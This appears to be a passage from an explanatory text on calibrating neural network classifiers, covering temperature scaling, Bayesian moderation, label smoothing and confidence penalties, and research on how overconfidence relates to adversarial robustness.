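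Temperature scaling corrects confidence by dividing all logits by one number T before the softmax. A developer chooses T by minimising the cross-entropy on held-out data, with the weights fixed. Suppose a two-class network is 99% confident in every prediction but gets only 90% of the held-out inputs right. The gap between its two logits is always 4.6, but a confidence of 90% corresponds to a gap of 2.2, so the best T is 4.6/2.2, or about 2.1.

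Guo and colleagues compared this method with several others. Histogram binning replaces the confidence in each bin with the accuracy measured there. Matrix scaling multiplies the list of logits by a fitted matrix and adds a fitted constant to each. These are some of the resulting ECEs, in percentage points:

| Data and network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Matrix scaling |
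|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 4.9 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 13.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 4.4 | Did not converge |
| Reuters news, three-layer network | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Guo and colleagues write that temperature scaling beat every other method on images. Their figures contain a few exceptions, such as ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, but no other method did so well so consistently. Matrix scaling overfitted badly on CIFAR-100 because it had to fit 10,100 parameters for the 100 classes using only 5,000 held-out images. The Reuters network was already well calibrated, so there was little to correct.

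Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the method for calibration. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace it to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same parameter to test whether the probabilities of a two-class model were calibrated.

They also prove that the held-out loss is a convex function of 1/T, with exactly one minimum if the held-out data contain at least one error. At that minimum, the average loss equals the loss expected if the rescaled probabilities were correct. If the held-out data contain no errors, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fitted network becomes 100% confident in every prediction. A held-out set with no errors is probably too small. Requiring T to be at least 1 is a simple safeguard, because the correction can then only lower confidence.

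Mattei and Loureiro's main new result is that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes the predicted class, so any more flexible method that preserves the class must be nonlinear. They also report that matrix scaling, which failed in 2017, has since become competitive when developers regularise it carefully, so the failure was partly due to how it was fitted.

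### What a temperature cannot separate

Dividing the logits of the steep three-class network by a temperature of 5 makes it much less confident. At x = 0.53 the logits 0, 5 and 10 become 0, 1 and 2, and the confidence in C falls from 99.3% to 66.5%. The predicted class is still C, though, and the borders stay at 0.50 and 0.52. An input at 0.49 still needs a change of only 0.01 to be classified as B.

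The confidence also remains nearly constant within each cell. B's logit is −5 at x = 0 and −4.9995 at x = 0.49, so the network now predicts A with 66.5% confidence at both, although the first input is 50 times as far from the border. In 32-bit arithmetic, all three logits are identical at x = 0 and x = 0.48, so no function of the logits can give those two inputs different confidences. A user who reviews every prediction below 90% confidence would have checked two narrow strips of inputs before the correction, but would have to check every input after it.

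Lowering the gain of the hidden units can separate such inputs. Suppose half of a held-out set lies at x = 0 and always belongs to A. The other half lies at x = 0.49, where 70% belong to A and 30% to B. The table compares the best temperature with the best hidden gain, both chosen to minimise the held-out cross-entropy:

| | Steep network, g = 1000 | Temperature 2.5 | Hidden gain lowered to 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
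| Confidence at x = 0 (100% correct) | 99.3% | 86.6% | 99.3% |
| Confidence at x = 0.49 (70% correct) | 99.3% | 86.6% | 73% |
| ECE | 14.3 points | 1.6 points | 1.9 points |
| Mean cross-entropy | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

Temperature scaling is slightly better by ECE alone. But its confidence is 13 points too low at x = 0 and 17 points too high at x = 0.49, and these gaps cancel in the ECE because both inputs fall into the same bin. The difference does show up in the cross-entropy, so a developer should report both.

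Unlike temperature scaling, lowering the hidden gain moves the class borders somewhat in most networks, so the developer has to measure accuracy again. In this example, it provides only a warning about the input at 0.49 and doesn't make it any safer, since the border is still 0.01 away.

With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change which predictions are the least confident. A hospital with time to review only the 100 least confident predictions a day would pick the same 100 before and after scaling.

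A fitted temperature is also reliable only if future data resemble the held-out data. Suppose inputs of class A have a true value of 0.45 and the sensor error has a standard deviation of 0.02. Then 0.6% of measurements cross the border at 0.50. If the sensor deteriorates and the standard deviation rises to 0.05, 16% cross it, but the steep network is as confident as before. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, cite a 2019 comparison by Snoek and colleagues in which better calibration on familiar data usually did not carry over to shifted data.

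### Calibration of current models

Temperature scaling is still the most popular correction, according to Mattei and Loureiro, and the widely used library scikit-learn now includes it. They still describe neural network classifiers as generally overconfident.

For language models, they distinguish between calibration of the probability of the next token and calibration of the probability that an answer to a question is correct. Citing 2025 work by Nakkiran and colleagues, they write that language models are fairly well calibrated in both respects after pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, but that reinforcement-learning fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning then make calibration worse. They do not say by how much. The finding suggests that the 2017 figures are a poor guide to language models, because the loss of calibration now comes from a later phase of training that the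 older image classifiers did not have.

Most language models also have a temperature setting, but people generally use it to make the text more or less varied, not to calibrate the probabilities. The setting rescales the probabilities of each token separately, so raising it can lower the entropy, a measure of overall uncertainty, of the whole text. Mattei and Loureiro give an example with two tokens, each either 0 or 1. The first is 1 with a probability of 51%. After a 1, the second token is again 1 with a probability of 51%, but after a 0 it is almost certainly 0. At low temperatures a first token of 1 is more likely, and the second is then hard to predict. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.33 makes a first token of 0 more common and lowers the entropy of the pair from 1.08 to 1.06 nats. A higher temperature never lowers the entropy of a single prediction by a classifier.

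### Averaging over uncertain weights

Training data rarely determine a network's weights exactly. MacKay (1992), in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, therefore argued that a classifier should average its output over all plausible weights instead of using only the most probable ones. He called the result a moderated output. For a network with two classes and a sigmoid output, the calculation has four steps:

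1. Train the network with weight decay to find the most probable weights.
2. Approximate the spread of plausible weights by a normal distribution. The more sharply the loss rises around its minimum, the narrower the spread. This is the Laplace approximation.
3. Calculate the logit a at the most probable weights and its variance v over the plausible ones, for the input in question.
4. Average the sigmoid over this distribution of logits.

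The average in the last step has no exact formula. Ting obtains a close approximation by replacing s(a) with Φ(a√(π/8)), which has the same slope at a = 0:

moderated output ≈ s(a / √(1 + πv/8))

A logit of 10 normally gives 99.995% confidence. If the logit has a variance of 10, the confidence falls to 98.9%, and with a variance of 100 it falls to 83%.

The formula has the same form as the one Reed and colleagues found for noisy inputs, except that the variance comes from the weights. Reed and Marks therefore compare moderation to lowering the gain of the sigmoid. Unlike a temperature, the variance differs from input to input, so two inputs with the same logit can have different confidences. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) uses a similar factor to limit overconfidence far from all training data, which is a separate fault from overconfidence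 near a border.

MacKay reported that moderation improved performance, and that the same framework could be used to choose the strength of weight decay. But moderation divides the logit by a positive number, so the predicted class stays the same. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* studies a model in which applying the Laplace approximation to a classifier leaves its errors unchanged and always lowers its confidence. If the original classifier is already underconfident, moderation makes its calibration worse.

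Saturated hidden units can also hide the variance. Developers commonly estimate it from the slope of the logit with respect to each weight, and that slope is almost zero for the weights leading into a saturated unit. Suppose the bias of h₁ in the steep network is uncertain by a standard deviation of 10, which shifts its switching point by 0.01. At x = 0.49, the slope-based estimate of the uncertainty in B's logit is only 0.0045, but about 16% of the plausible biases put the switching point below 0.49 and change the prediction to B. Drawing sample weights and running the network with each would reveal this uncertainty, but it would take many more calculations.

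### Label smoothing and confidence penalties

A developer can also discourage extreme confidence during training. Label smoothing takes a small share ε of the probability from the true class and spreads it evenly over all Z classes, so the target is 1 − ε + ε/Z for the true class and ε/Z for every other class. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. The loss on an example is then lowest when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln 91, or about 4.5. Without smoothing, the loss keeps falling as this gap grows.

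Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, compared label smoothing with a penalty on low entropy:

loss = −ln p − βH, with H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Here p is the probability of the true class, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The entropy H is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Pereyra and colleagues show that the two methods are closely related, since both penalise the difference between the network's probabilities and a uniform distribution, but measure it in opposite directions.

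Label smoothing and the confidence penalty have different effects on a saturated softmax. Suppose there are ten classes and the true class's logit is 20 higher than each of the others. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 still pulls that logit down, with a derivative of 0.09. With the confidence penalty and β = 0.1, the derivative is only about 0.00000002, because the slope of the entropy approaches zero as the probabilities of the other classes do. The confidence penalty therefore needs to act before the logits become large.

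The same value also has a different effect in each method. With ten classes and a confidence penalty, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 99.96% when β = 0.1 and at 48% when β = 1. Pereyra and colleagues found that β = 0.1 worked best on CIFAR-10 and β = 1 on MNIST, while ε = 0.1 worked best for label smoothing on both.

They judged the methods mainly by error rate, where the gains were small:

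| Training | MNIST errors | CIFAR-10 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 1.28% | 7.04% |
| Label smoothing | 1.23% | 6.89% |
| Confidence penalty | 1.17% | 6.77% |

(On CIFAR-10, they combined both methods with dropout, which switches off random units during training.)

On MNIST, the network trained with dropout gave nearly every class a probability close to 0 or 1, while the other two methods spread the probabilities out. Less extreme probabilities are not necessarily better calibrated, since a network that is right 99.9% of the time but only 91% confident is underconfident. Both methods also act on the outputs, so a network can produce less extreme probabilities by keeping its output weights small while its hidden units stay saturated.

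### Are overconfident networks easier to fool?

Galloway and colleagues claimed in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* that an overconfident model is more likely to be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. This reverses the common description of perturbations as a cause of confident errors. They started from images of random noise and changed them step by step to raise the probability of a chosen class. Published CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial training assigned 100% confidence to images that people could not recognise. A much smaller network, trained with both weight decay and adversarial training, assigned only 29% to 54% confidence to its images.

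The comparison supports the claim only in part. Under PGD with changes of up to 8/255, the published network had 45.8% accuracy and the small one 40.2%, so the more confident network was correct more often. However, the small network kept 72% of its unchanged-image accuracy under attack, while the published one kept about 52%. The noise test also measures confidence far from the training data, not calibration on real images. The two networks differed in size as well as in training.

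Qin and colleagues tested one network each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each real test image, they searched for the shortest change, in Euclidean length, that altered the predicted class. They sorted the images by this length into ten equal groups and measured confidence and accuracy in each.

Accuracy and confidence both rose with distance from the border, but confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. The gap was generally largest for the images that were easiest to attack and close to zero for the hardest. ImageNet was a partial exception, because the most fragile tenth of its images was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that its larger training set reduced overfitting. They also trained each network five times and found that the predicted probabilities varied most for the fragile images.

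We would expect this from borders with narrow transition bands, because images near a border are harder to classify but confidence doesn't fall far enough to reflect it. A single temperature is unlikely to close gaps of such different sizes. If it corrects the average, it can leave the classifier overconfident on the fragile images and underconfident on the others, as in the example with x = 0 and x = 0.49.

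Qin and colleagues therefore gave each group of training images its own amount of label smoothing. They grouped the images by distance to the border, which they estimated by attacking an ordinary network in advance. Confidence would not have separated the images, because it is close to 100% on nearly all of them. After each pass through the data, the method compares confidence with accuracy in the matching group of held-out images and adjusts the target for the true class. If confidence is 90% and accuracy 80%, an adjustment rate of 0.1 lowers the target by 0.01. The researchers report better calibration than with uniform label smoothing, particularly on shifted data. The distance to the border can indicate where confidence needs correcting, but correcting confidence does not by itself increase the distance.

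Qin and colleagues compared images within a network, while Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared whole networks. They took 71 published adversarially trained networks and trained each architecture again without adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks were consistently less confident in their errors, even on unchanged images. Under PGD attack, the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

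A classifier can become less confident in its errors without becoming better calibrated. Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong predictions. By this measure, a perfectly calibrated classifier that is 99% confident in everything, and right 99% of the time, has an overconfidence of 99%. They note that adversarially trained networks are not always better calibrated, especially on unchanged images. Two of the architectures with unusually low confidence were also underconfident when they were right. Some of the adversarially trained networks had also learned from extra data that their counterparts lacked, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

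Grabinski and colleagues also tested whether a user could spot errors by their low confidence. This worked for the adversarially trained networks on familiar kinds of images, but on attacks unlike those in training, it worked about as poorly as it did for ordinary networks.

### Correlation and cause

These studies show that overconfidence and fragility often occur together, but not that one causes the other. Changing the temperature changes a network's confidence without making its predictions any easier or harder to flip, so the level of confidence cannot itself cause the fragility.

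It is more plausible that overconfidence and brittleness share a cause than that one produces the other. Long training without enough regularisation can both enlarge the logits and tilt the border toward directions in which the data hardly vary. Adversarial training acts on both faults because it penalises a network for being confidently wrong close to each training input. So although it lowers confidence and increases robustness, this doesn't mean that the lower confidence produced the robustness.

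Calibration on ordinary data does not protect against an attacker. Suppose a classifier is 99% confident about each of 1,000 inputs and gets 990 right, so its ECE is zero. If every input is 0.01 from a steep border, an attacker can push the 990 correct ones across it. The classifier is then wrong on all 1,000 inputs but still about 99% confident, and its ECE rises to about 99 points. The temperature was correct for the data it was fitted on, but it is not correct for the inputs the attacker has changed.

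Temperature scaling can also make a network look weaker in tests without making it weaker. Raising the temperature reduces the saturation of the softmax, so a gradient attack may find errors that rounding had hidden. Galloway and colleagues point out the opposite problem with defensive distillation, an earlier defence that also relied on a softmax temperature. It made networks seem secure until stronger attacks defeated it.

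### Changing the confidence without changing the class

An attacker may need to change only the confidence, not the predicted class. If a person reviews every prediction below 95% confidence, an attacker could lower the confidence of many correct predictions to overload the reviewer, or raise the confidence of wrong ones to avoid review. In the gentle three-class network, moving an input from 0.40 to 0.45 lowers the confidence in A from 97.8% to 90.6%. In the steep network, the same move has no visible effect because both inputs lie far outside its transition band. A gentle slope gives more warning near the border, but it also lets an attacker manipulate the confidence of more inputs.

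Szegedy and colleagues used limits on how much each layer can stretch a change to bound the distance to an error. These limits also bound how far the confidence can fall. At x = 0 in the gentle network, a change of up to 0.01 can reduce A's lead over B by at most 0.71 and its lead over C by at most 1.0, so the confidence, initially 99.3%, cannot fall below 98.6%. For the steep network, the corresponding limits are 50 times as large and guarantee nothing, although its actual confidence at x = 0 hardly changes.

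Grabinski and colleagues describe a method that trains a network to give all classes equal probability on attacked images while remaining confident on unchanged ones. A user could then reject attacked images because of their low confidence, even if the network misclassifies them. The method would still have to work on attacks that the network did not see in training, which is where the confidence of the 71 adversarially trained networks failed.
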